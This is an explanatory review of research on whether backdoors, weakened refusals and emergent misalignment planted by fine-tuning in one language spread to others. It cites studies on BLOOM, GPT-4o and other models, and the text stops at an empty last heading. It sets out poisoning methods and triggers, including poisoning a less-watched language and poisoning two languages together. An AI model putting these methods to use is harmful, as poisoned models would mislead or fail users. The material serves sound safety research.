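# Do fine-tuned backdoors and misaligned behaviours spread to languages they were never trained in?

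## What it means for a trained behaviour to cross into another language

Cross-language transfer occurs when a language model shows a trained behaviour in a language that was absent from the data used to train that behaviour. The behaviour is often a useful skill. For example, a company that tunes a model on English customer questions may find that it also handles Spanish ones better. Unwanted behaviour can transfer too. Someone who tampers with a model's French training data may change its answers in Thai, and a developer who weakens a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests while tuning it in Portuguese may also weaken that tendency in English.

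Unwanted behaviours can transfer between languages, sometimes almost completely, but the extent varies greatly with the model, the pair of languages and the kind of behaviour. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, used French data alone to plant a hidden refusal in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it appeared on 99.5% of test prompts, averaged over twelve languages including French. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried cross-language attacks on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and found no transfer. Findings in this literature disagree partly because the models differ and partly because researchers use the word "transfer" for different tests.

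### How a model acquires a behaviour

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. For most models, that text contains many languages in very unequal amounts. During pretraining, the model learns these languages and develops internal activity that partly overlaps between them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant, each example pairs a request with a good response, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable given the request. He et al. used 5,000 such pairs in each of their twelve languages.

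If W₀ is one of a model's many matrices before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ is the change that fine-tuning made to it. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to produce this difference with less compute. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product, times a scaling factor, serves as ΔW. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000. The scaling factor sets how strongly the adapter acts and can change how much behaviour crosses between languages.

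### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means adding bad examples to data that somebody else will use for training. Instruction datasets are convenient targets because many are crowdsourced or drawn from open community collections. He et al. point out that filters for bad data work best in languages with plenty of text, so an attacker could poison a less closely watched language and affect users of another. The poisoned share of the data can be small. In their single-language attacks on the open model BLOOM, they altered 20% of one language's examples, or 1.7% of the whole dataset.

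Poisoned data can install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. Li and colleagues also describe backdoors triggered by a topic, a particular mixture of languages, or the use of one language.

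Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. A study needs both, because a broken model that refuses everything would have a 100% attack success rate. Khilar's working backdoors had attack success rates near 100% and clean accuracy of about 88%, the usual level for that task.

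Clean accuracy needs to be checked in every language tested. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025) reports it for six languages. The models in the study rate how toxic a sentence is, and the backdoor makes them rate a harmless sentence as toxic when it contains the rare word "cf". Poisoning a Llama model's English data raised English attack success to 69%, but English clean accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 86.2% for the unpoisoned model, a gap the model's owner would probably notice.

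Researchers also have to decide what counts as the behaviour. For one attack, He and colleagues counted how often a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU!!!", appeared, which is easy in any language. For refusals, they translated BLOOM's non-English answers into English and had another model judge them, so an error in translation or judgement could change the score for one language but not another.

### Four languages in one experiment

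Take an invented case. Someone fine-tunes an assistant on French requests. Most have ordinary answers, but whenever a request ends with "Il pleut à Lyon" ("It is raining in Lyon"), the training answer is a polite refusal in French. The model learns this well. Anyone who now wants to know whether the refusal crosses into other languages has four languages to choose: that of the training data, that of the trigger, that of the rest of the prompt, and that of the answer. With French training data throughout, here are some of the possible tests:

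| Request | Trigger sentence | Answer requested in | What a refusal would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | French | The training worked |
| Spanish | French | Spanish | The original characters still work in new surroundings |
| Spanish | Spanish ("Llueve en Lyon") | Spanish | The trigger's meaning is enough |
| French | Spanish | French | The translated sentence works inside a French request |
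| French | French | Thai | The refusal survives a change of output language |

The second row uses a fixed trigger, which keeps the same characters whatever the surrounding language. The third uses a translated trigger, which is a harder test because the model has never seen those Spanish words followed by a refusal. In the last row, everything that sets off the backdoor is still in French, so a success there does not show that someone writing in Thai would get the refusal. Replacing the French training data with Chinese would test a separate question, whether backdoors spread more readily from some languages than from others.

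He and colleagues varied all four. They poisoned data in languages including French and Chinese, translated the trigger in most tests but kept it in English in some, wrote prompts in twelve languages and requested answers in up to 26. Their well-known figure of 99% average success across 26 languages belongs to the case in the last row of the table, where the request and trigger stayed in French or Chinese and only the answer changed language. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe this as a backdoor activated across dozens of languages, which makes it sound as if the prompts varied that widely, but the separate test that did vary the prompt language covered only twelve.

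A test can also miss a behaviour when the model answers in a language the scoring doesn't count. In He and colleagues' tests of hate speech and English refusals, Meta's Llama 3 at first looked nearly immune, with an average success rate below 12%. But the model was often giving the bad answer in a language other than English, and the scoring counted only English answers. The rate rose considerably once they counted both.

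Beniwal and colleagues ran a different kind of test, using a fixed trigger. In their published template, the instruction is in English and only the sentence to classify is in the tested language. Their "Hindi" results therefore describe how a model responds to a Hindi sentence inside an English request.

### Reading a grid of trained and tested languages

The natural way to lay out such results is a grid, with one row for each trained language (the language of the data that taught the behaviour) and one column for each tested language (the language of the later prompts). Researchers use the same layout for ordinary skills. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, has a grid of 14 by 14, built by tuning a separate model on each language and running it on all fourteen test sets. Here is a small invented grid of attack success rates for the refusal backdoor, in per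 cent:

| Trained in | Tested in French | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99 | 85 | 12 |
| Spanish | 70 | 98 | 9 |
| Thai | 4 | 6 | 97 |

The diagonal cells, which run from 99 down to 97, measure success when the training and test languages are the same. They show that the training worked, but only the other six cells measure transfer. Each row shows how far a behaviour spreads from one trained language, and each column shows how much training in the other languages affects one tested language. The grid need not be symmetrical. Here, French data affects Spanish more than Spanish data affects French.

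If a backdoor rarely works in the language it was trained in, you can't tell from its results in other languages whether a working backdoor would spread. At the smallest dose of poison that Beniwal and colleagues tried, the backdoor in their English-trained Llama model worked only 1.8% of the time in English. Low rates in the other five languages are therefore no evidence that a working English backdoor stays in English.

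Averages can mislead for the same reason. In the invented grid, the mean of all nine cells is 53%, but the mean of the six transfer cells is 31%. People have misread real results this way. Beniwal and colleagues report cross-lingual transfer of 13.48% for Aya, a multilingual model, but that is the mean of all 36 cells in its grid, including the six on the diagonal. Without the diagonal, the mean is 1.2%, so there was almost no transfer. For their Gemma model, the same correction lowers the mean only from 71.6% to 66.4%.

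Many studies test only some of the possible pairs of training and test languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* trains in English only and tests in eight languages, including English, so it measures transfer to seven languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested each model in English and in the language of its tuning data. Their tests don't show, for example, how tuning in Portuguese affects a model's behaviour in Hindi.

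### Subtracting the rate before training

A transfer cell can include behaviour the assistant already showed before training, so measuring transfer requires subtracting that earlier rate. If the assistant already refused 10% of the Thai requests before it was trained in French, then transfer accounts for two percentage points of the 12% it refused afterwards.

For some backdoors this hardly matters. Before poisoning, the models of Beniwal and colleagues gave the attacker's label on fewer than 1% of inputs in every language. It matters much more when the behaviour is one that models already show to some degree, and show unequally across languages. Hawkins and colleagues tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on 1,000 harmless Portuguese examples and measured how often it complied with a set of 440 harmful requests. They did this at two settings of the LoRA scaling factor. The first three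 columns of figures below are percentages or percentage points:

| Adapter and tested language | Before | After | Rise | Rise as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, English | 30.2 | 36.8 | 6.6 | 0.09 |
| Weaker, Portuguese | 17.7 | 42.5 | 24.8 | 0.30 |
| Stronger, English | 30.2 | 72.0 | 41.8 | 0.60 |
| Stronger, Portuguese | 17.7 | 60.3 | 42.6 | 0.52 |

With the weaker adapter, the two rates after tuning look fairly similar, but the rise in Portuguese is almost four times the rise in English. With the stronger adapter the model ends up worse in English, and yet the two rises are about equal. A raw rate can even mislead about the direction of change. Qwen3-0.6B, another small model in the same study, complied with 36.5% of the harmful English requests after Hindi tuning, which looks bad until one sees that it had complied with 83.2% before. (Hawkins and colleagues suspect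 that this model was simply breaking down.)

The last column of the table applies a correction from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A rate that starts at 30% has less room to rise than one that starts at 18%, so they divide the rise by the room available:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Here the rates are fractions between 0 and 1. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative value means the model improved. Domingues and colleagues devised this measure to compare different kinds of misbehaviour, but the same problem arises when comparing languages. The measure can change the order of the results, as it does for the stronger adapter, where English now ranks higher. Neither version is the only correct measure, and readers can calculate both if a study reports the rate before training for every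 tested language.

Subtraction removes behaviour the model already showed before fine-tuning, but it does not separate the effect of the bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself, and the Portuguese data in the table contained no bad examples. For most of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues therefore train a second model on the same prompts with good answers. In the invented case, this would mean fine-tuning another copy of the assistant on the same French requests, with ordinary answers throughout, and checking whether its Thai refusals also rise.

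### Three families of behaviour

Researchers have measured the transfer of three families of behaviour. Triggered backdoors, like the Lyon sentence, appear only when the input contains a particular feature. Models with weakened refusals are generally less likely to decline harmful requests, with no trigger needed, and fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to cause this. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, as when a model trained on insecure code starts giving violent advice. Domingues and colleagues define it strictly, requiring that the new harm lie outside the subject of the training data and not be mere incompetence. The families can overlap, and Li and colleagues point out that a single attack may both plant a trigger and shift a model's refusals in general.

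## How languages share a model's internal representations

A language model uses the same parameters for every language, so it has no separate French part to fine-tune. Text in different languages produces different internal activity, and a change trained in one language should spread to another to the extent that the activity is similar in both.

### One sentence through the layers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the model's layers update in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

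Suppose the text is "L'automne, l'hiver, le printemps et l'été sont les quatre" and the next word should be "saisons". In the early layers, much of the activity is specific to French, because the model is still joining fragments into French words. In the middle layers, the hidden states resemble those for the English "Autumn, winter, spring and summer are the four". The late layers turn the result back into French, so the model outputs "saisons" rather than "seasons".

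Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, observed this pattern using a second network, the transcoder, which imitates the first one's computations with many separate features. Only a few features are active at a time, so one can check which languages activate each of them. The researchers did this on 600,000 short sequences, split evenly between English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and gave each feature f a score:

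H(f) = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language l. The score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for one equally active in two, and 1 for one equally active in all five.

Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on text that was between 20% and 90% English. In every mixture the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, even when each of the other languages supplied only 2.5% of the text. Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, had the same pattern. The score also peaked in layers 5 and 6 of a model trained without any English, which is evidence against an earlier suggestion that models internally translate everything into English. The team's 4-layer models had no such peak, so some depth seems necessary.

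The late layers contain a few features that are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. Switching these off and switching on another language's features moved that language's words well up the model's ranking, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

### Shared machinery for grammar

A feature that is active in five languages may still have no effect on the model's answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to interfere with the model while it runs. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on subject-verb agreement (the rule behind "he speaks" but "I speak") in 29 languages and six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

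The researchers use activation patching on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They give the model a prompt with the subject "I" and replace one head's output with the output it had for the same prompt with "he". If the model then shifts towards "speaks", that head helps carry information about the subject. A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "speaks".

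Repeating this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in one language. Among languages that conjugate their verbs, the maps for pairs of languages had an average correlation of 0.59, with wide variation (standard deviation 0.32). Heads that mattered in both languages also attended to similar parts of the prompt (similarity of about 0.93), but that comparison used only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), which makes a high similarity more likely.

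English verbs mostly stay the same whatever the subject, but they do change in the third person singular, and there English resembled the conjugating languages more closely. Sharing therefore seems to depend on whether two languages require the same operation. Refusing a request is presumably the same operation in every language, and Gidi and colleagues cite earlier work that found shared structure for safety-related behaviour. But they analysed only prompts on which the model produced the right verb form, so their figures are weak evidence about languages that a model handles badly.

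In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an intervention developed in one language works in another. In four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, they looked for a single direction in the hidden states that controls, for example, whether an English verb is singular or plural. They then moved the hidden states along the same direction while the model processed Italian or Bulgarian. Across 15 languages and three grammatical rules, directions found in one language worked better in another than the controls did, even when the languages used different scripts, and they worked best between languages with similar grammar. This is fairly close to a fine-tuned behaviour spreading between languages, except that the researchers steered activity the model already had instead of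 training it to do something new.

### Why a trained change can travel

Consider a single linear layer, which multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix W to give an output y = Wh. Let h_s be the hidden state for a request in the trained language and h_t the hidden state for a request in the tested language. During training, the loss measures how far the model is from the desired answer, and its gradient with respect to the output, g, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient with respect to the matrix is then g h_sᵀ, so one training step of size η makes this change:

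ΔW = −η g h_sᵀ

Applying the changed matrix to each hidden state shows how much its output has moved:

- trained language: ΔW h_s = −η g (h_s · h_s)
- tested language: ΔW h_t = −η g (h_s · h_t)

Both outputs move along the same line and differ only in how far they move, which depends on the dot product of the two hidden states. If the hidden states have equal length, the change in the tested language equals the change in the trained language multiplied by the cosine similarity of the hidden states, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

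Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of −4 in every language. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the behaviour, so −4 means a probability of about 2%. Training adds 6 to the log-odds in the trained language. In each tested language, it adds 6 multiplied by that language's similarity to the trained one. The last column shows the results with twice as much training.

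| Similarity to the trained language | Log-odds after adding 6 | Rate | Rate if training adds 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the trained language) | 2.0 | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 27% | 88% |
| 0.2 | −2.8 | 6% | 17% |

Stronger training changes little in the trained language, where the behaviour was already near its maximum, but it can turn a partial spread to other languages into an almost complete one. In the Gemma model that Hawkins and colleagues tuned in Portuguese, switching to the stronger adapter likewise raised harmful compliance more in English than in Portuguese.

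Real models have many layers, and the hidden states themselves move as training goes on. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a more general formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for how one training step on input x with answer y changes the prediction for another input x′:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the push from the training example, and A converts a change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probabilities. K replaces the dot product and compares how the outputs for the two inputs depend on all the model's parameters. The formula is accurate only for small steps. It is more useful if K doesn't change much during training, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found K relatively stable in an example with images of handwritten digits.

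The illustration also leaves out the training examples that lack the behaviour, which matter a great deal for backdoors. In the invented French case, training on requests with the Lyon sentence pushes the model towards refusing, and training on ordinary requests pushes it away. If a Spanish request resembles both kinds equally, the two effects largely cancel. A Spanish translation of the trigger works only if adding it shifts the hidden state in much the same direction as adding the French sentence does. The model's representations of two languages can be very similar overall and still not meet this condition.

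How far a trained behaviour spreads may also depend on which layers the training changes. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Arabic, Chinese or German text, the features changed most in the late layers, which are more language-specific. That training was meant to improve the model's command of the language, and training on refusals or harmful answers may affect different layers. The more it changes the late layers, the less its effects should spread to other languages.

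### Better alignment without better transfer

If a fine-tuned change transfers between languages because they produce similar activity in the model, language pairs with more similar representations should show more transfer. Some results on ordinary tasks fit this prediction. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between representational similarity and gains in translation quality.

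In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. They gave six models four examples in one language and a question in another, on seven tasks. Similarity between the two languages' representations in a model's last layer predicted scores much better than similarity in grammar, sounds or ancestry. But they used raw scores rather than gains, so part of the relationship may arise because languages the model knows well could have both high similarity and high scores.

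Researchers who raised similarity on purpose got less encouraging results. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) pretrained 39 models of 1 billion parameters on one or two languages each, using different tokenizers (which split text into tokens). The tokenizers divided their vocabulary among 419, 20, five or two languages. The researchers measured alignment as the share of sentences whose closest match was their own translation, in both directions. Tokenizers covering fewer languages raised this share substantially in the early and middle layers. Between English and German, for example, it first reached 90% at layer 10 instead of layer 13.

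Researchers measured transfer by comparing a bilingual model's prediction error in one language with that of a monolingual model trained on the same amount of that language. Transfer was within half a percentage point of the average for every tokenizer.

In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model that analyses text but does not write it, to represent translations more similarly in four language pairs. They then fine-tuned it on English examples of two tasks and tested it in nine other languages. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the alignment raised or lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points. When they froze the model and trained only a final linear layer, sentence-classification accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points in every version with sentence-level alignment,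 but fell by 6 to 20 points with word alignment alone.

These findings are compatible. The frozen model nearly matches the case in the derivation, a single linear layer acting on fixed hidden states, and bringing whole sentences closer together did help it on a task about whole sentences. Full fine-tuning also changes the hidden states. Veitsman and colleagues found that the gradients for alignment and for the task were often nearly perpendicular, and sometimes opposed, so the second round of training could fail to build on the first or could undo it. Accuracy on sentences also started at 88% with full fine-tuning, against 72% with the frozen model, which left less room for a gain.

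The tokenizer experiment measured whether a sentence's closest match was its translation, which is less directly related to the dot products in the derivation. A translation can be the closest match at a cosine of 0.3 or 0.9, so better matching need not mean larger dot products. Two languages also compete for the same parameters in pretraining. Adding English made the Arabic and Chinese models slightly worse, but a few thousand fine-tuning examples may not have this effect.

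Another measurement in the same study did change with the tokenizer. The researchers disabled the neurons that mattered most for recalling a fact in one language and measured how much recall fell in the other, as a fraction of the fall from disabling the neurons that mattered most in that other language. This fraction was higher with the two-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, rising from 0.10 to 0.33 for English and Arabic and from 0.34 to 0.56 for English and French. Better alignment came with more sharing of particular facts but no general benefit from the second language. The sharing of particular facts is probably more relevant to hidden behaviours, because the question is whether one trained association carries over to another language.

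In-context learning differs from fine-tuning because the examples and the question are in the same prompt, and the model has to relate them directly. Similarity between languages' internal representations could therefore help in-context learning without affecting what fine-tuning does. This similarity also tends to accompany related grammar and shared vocabulary, and raising it artificially does not supply these.

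### Which languages receive the most

The account predicts that transfer will be uneven, and on ordinary tasks it is. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune nine models on one benchmark in one language at a time, with at most 300 examples, and tested them in ten other languages. The average gain on the same benchmark in another language was 1.25 percentage points, about 62% of the gain in the trained language. Averages for individual language pairs ranged from 0.28 points (trained in Italian, tested in Bengali) to 2.99 (trained in Portuguese, tested in Spanish). Gains tended to be smaller when the two languages' grammars differed more (rank correlation −0.61).

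The tested language affected gains more than the trained language did. The target accounted for a reported 75% of the variation in gains, but much of that share probably reflects the benchmarks, because gains differed far more between benchmarks than between languages. The share within Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was 52%, which is a better guide to the effect of language.

Transfer also differed by direction. Italian training added 0.28 points in Bengali, while Bengali training added 1.08 in Italian. The simple derivation can't explain this by itself, because h_s · h_t is the same whichever language comes first. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for a single training step in the more general formula. The difference has to come from something these accounts leave out. One possible cause is that the languages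 start from different log-odds. If training adds 3 to the log-odds in both, the one that began at −4 reaches 27% and the one that began at −2 reaches 73%. Another is that a model may not understand Bengali questions well enough to use what it has learned.

Philippy and colleagues report a correlation of −0.93 between a language's average score as the source of the examples and its average score as the language of the question. This is poor evidence of an even stronger asymmetry, in which weak languages make the best sources, because the correlation would be −1 even if all languages were equally good sources. Each language's source average leaves out questions in that language. English questions are the easiest, so leaving them out lowers the average for English as a source.

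It is less clear how pretraining affects the overlap between languages. Gidi and colleagues found that it tended to increase across saved versions of a BLOOM model from 1,000 to 300,000 steps of pretraining. Model size may also matter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much individual training texts affect a model's answers. In a model with 810 million parameters, the English texts that most influenced the answer to an English query had almost no influence when the same query was in Korean or Turkish. This influence across languages grew steadily with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. Boguraev and colleagues found no clear effect of size, but their largest model had only 3.4 billion parameters.

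The amount of pretraining text in a language only partly predicts how well its grammar directions work in other languages. In mGPT, the only model for which Boguraev and colleagues could check this, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, depending on the grammatical rule. When a language's grammar was close to that of many others, its directions tended to work better in other languages, and their directions tended to work better in it. These correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages, so they are suggestive at best.

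Models also differ in ways none of this predicts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues studied nine models and found that, for a given trained language, the ranking of other languages by how much they gained barely correlated from one model to another (median rank correlation 0.03). Broad groupings were more consistent, with Romance languages generally gaining more than Hindi and Bengali.

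## Backdoors whose trigger is translated

If a backdoor still works when its trigger is translated, the model has probably tied the behaviour to the trigger's meaning. The first researchers to study how backdoors spread between languages worked on machine translation and kept the trigger's spelling unchanged. Later researchers, working on general-purpose assistants, translated the trigger.

### An early attack on machine translation

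In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models that each translate between English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil. To attack translation from Indonesian into English, they poisoned only the data for translating Malay into Javanese, which stood in for a low-resource pair that few people check. In their example, an Indonesian sentence about Einstein is translated into English as one about "Dopey Einstein".

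Wang and colleagues poisoned less than 0.01% of almost 99 million sentence pairs, yet the attack worked on 13% to 20% of Indonesian sentences containing a trigger, depending on how they made the poisoned examples. They reached 20% by placing altered Indonesian–English sentence pairs among the Malay–Javanese ones, so the model had seen poisoned text in the languages under attack, labelled as Malay–Javanese. This method also damaged translation from Malay into Javanese, whose score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 16.0 to 11.2. Changing only single words in Malay–Javanese pairs gave a success rate of 13% to 14%, and translation quality held up.

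The trigger words kept their spelling throughout, which suits Malay and Indonesian because they share many words. In another experiment, the triggers were Tamil words in Tamil script, and the poisoned data was Tamil–Javanese. The attack worked about 90% of the time from Tamil into Javanese and 62% from Tamil into English, but never from English into Indonesian. Wang and colleagues concluded that the backdoor does not carry over to words with the same meaning in a different script.

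### One poisoned language

He et al., some of whom had worked on the translation study, got a different result with instruction-following models. They fine-tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model on data in twelve languages and poisoned 20% of the examples in one language by adding the sentence "I like this topic." to the request and replacing the answer. They then translated that sentence into each of the other eleven languages and tested the model in those languages.

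The backdoors had three target behaviours: a fixed hateful reply, a polite refusal with a plausible excuse, and an answer that mentions a brand (the defunct airline Pan American Airways). The refusals came in two versions, one always in English and one in the language of the request.

Here is part of their grid for the hateful reply, with attack success rates in per cent:

| Poisoned language | Tested in English | French | Portuguese | Vietnamese | Chinese |
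|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 2.8 | 15.5 | 26.2 | 41.3 |
| French | 20.5 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Portuguese | 1.2 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Vietnamese | 49.2 | 4.5 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 29.8 |
| Chinese | 74.3 | 8.0 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 100.0 |

The backdoor worked almost perfectly in every poisoned language. In the full grid, the 132 cells where the tested language was not the poisoned one average 7.5%. Five of them are above 50%, and 108 are below 10%. So a backdoor planted in one language of BLOOM mostly stayed in that language, with a few exceptions. Besides those in the table, Japanese poisoning produced the hateful reply on 82.2% of Korean requests, and Russian poisoning produced it on 70.2% of French ones.

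Related languages did not reliably share the backdoor. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured ordinary skills, training in Portuguese and testing in Spanish gave the largest gains of any pair. In He and colleagues' backdoor tests, the same pair gave 0.2% for the hateful reply but 49.3% for English refusals. It is unclear why the two behaviours differ so much. He and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so a single cell of their grid is weak evidence about a particular language pair.

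### Two poisoned languages

Transfer rose sharply when He and colleagues poisoned two languages together, one European (Portuguese) and one Asian (Vietnamese). The hateful reply appeared on an average of 71.3% of test requests across all twelve languages, and 65.5% across the ten that were not poisoned. In those ten languages, poisoning only Portuguese had produced an average of 0.2% and poisoning only Vietnamese 12.5%, so poisoning both had a far greater effect than the two separate effects added together.

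The same happened with Spanish and Indonesian, the pair that the researchers used for all the behaviours. In this table, the middle column averages over six poisoned languages, taken one at a time, and both columns leave out the poisoned languages themselves:

| Behaviour | One language poisoned | Spanish and Indonesian poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful reply | 9.9% | 53.9% |
| Refusal in English | 18.0% | 69.7% |
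| Refusal in the language of the request | 12.0% | 49.0% |
| Brand mention | 2.4% | 50.2% |

Brand mentions changed the most. BLOOM mentioned the airline on 3.0% of French requests that had the trigger when only Spanish was poisoned, on none when only Indonesian was poisoned, and on 99.8% when both were.

Poisoning two languages at the same rate also doubles the number of poisoned examples, but that can't explain the whole difference. When He and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the Spanish and 5% of the Indonesian data, half as many poisoned examples as in the single-language attacks, the model still gave the hateful reply over 40% of the time on average across the twelve languages. The single-language attacks averaged 11% when Spanish was poisoned and 13% when Indonesian was.

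A likely explanation is that a model poisoned in one language can link the bad answer either to the trigger's meaning or to its particular Spanish words. When the trigger also appears in Indonesian, the poisoned examples use different words but share a meaning. He et al. did not test this explanation. One could test it by poisoning two languages with unrelated trigger sentences and checking whether the jump disappears.

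### Languages missing from pretraining

Backdoors transferred least overall to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues attribute to these languages' absence from BLOOM's pretraining data. The brand results fit this explanation well. When Spanish and Indonesian were poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 97% in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, and at most 2% in the five languages missing from the pretraining data.

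Other results show that a backdoor can still spread to a language absent from pretraining. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese raised the rate of hateful replies to 100% in Russian but left it at 0% in German. Poisoning Japanese spread the backdoor to Korean, though both were missing from pretraining. BLOOM also saw 5,000 fine-tuning examples in each of these languages, so it had some exposure to them before the test.

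The researchers also plotted BLOOM's hidden states at the last token of each request, reduced to two dimensions. Requests on which the backdoor had transferred lay closer to those from the poisoned languages than requests on which it had not. The researchers take this closeness as the reason the backdoor transfers. The result fits the idea that similar internal activity carries a trained change between languages, but the causation could also run the other way. The last token comes just before the answer, so a model about to give the same hateful reply to two requests will probably have similar hidden states at that point, whatever led to the reply.

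### GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o

He and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to follow instructions, so the researchers tuned each model on the poisoned language alone. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the tuning data, compared with 1.7% for BLOOM, and no clean examples in other languages counteracted them. OpenAI's safeguards block hateful output, so the main test used refusals in the language of the request instead.

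In GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor trained in French worked over 95% of the time in the European languages and over 80% of the time in the Asian ones except Thai. A backdoor trained in Chinese worked 88.7% of the time on average across the twelve languages, and one trained in English 70.8%. A backdoor trained in Thai worked only 3.7% of the time on average in the other languages.

These gaps nearly vanished in GPT-4o. The paper reports averages of 99.5% for French and 99.7% for Chinese, though its figures for individual languages imply averages of at most 99.3% and 99.1%. English rose to 97.0%, and the Thai backdoor worked 95.0% of the time in other languages. Brand mentions also became more common. With French poisoning, their average rate in the Asian languages rose from 71.7% in GPT-3.5-turbo to 94.8% in GPT-4o.

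However, He and colleagues don't report how often the tuned GPT-4o refuses requests without the trigger. The French examples taught the model to refuse when the trigger was there and to answer when it wasn't, but in another language, such as Korean, it might have learned to refuse whether or not the trigger is there. There is some evidence of how BLOOM handles inputs without the trigger, because its accuracy on four multilingual benchmarks stayed within four percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. But the model only chooses between given answers on those benchmarks, so they could miss needless refusals.

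The missing number also matters for the best evidence that the backdoor depends on the trigger's meaning. He and colleagues replaced the trigger with four paraphrases, such as "This topic really interests me", and translated them. GPT-4o still refused more than 95% of the time. This suggests that the model had learned what the sentence means, but a model that refused after any friendly closing remark, or that had begun to refuse too often in general, would give the same result. Tests with an unrelated closing sentence and with no added sentence would distinguish these possibilities.

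### Topics and names as triggers

A trigger can be a topic or a name instead of a sentence. He et al. also made the two OpenAI models refuse requests about sport, or requests that mention Barack Obama, again using training data in French or Chinese. They report near-perfect success in all the languages tested.

The tests with the name covered French, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, which all write "Obama" differently, so a fixed string of characters can't account for the result. But a famous name is probably one of the easiest things for a model to match across scripts, because it always refers to the same person and sounds much the same.

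A topic has no fixed wording, so using one as the trigger comes closer to testing whether the backdoor responds to meaning alone. But the sports requests also came from a different source than the harmless ones. A model wrote the sports requests from English news stories, and Google Translate put them into the other languages, while the harmless requests came from a general instruction dataset. The tuned model might therefore have responded partly to style. Testing it on requests about politics or business, made from news stories in the same way, would show whether it was responding to sport specifically.

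Topic triggers also worked in some languages where the translated sentence did not. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, BLOOM gave the hateful reply to 78% of German sports requests and 37.5% of Thai ones, compared with 0% and 0.5% for the translated sentence. These figures need some caution because the same table lists 9% for Indonesian, a poisoned language, and 98.5% for Japanese, which suggests that those two column labels were swapped.

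### When only the answer changes language

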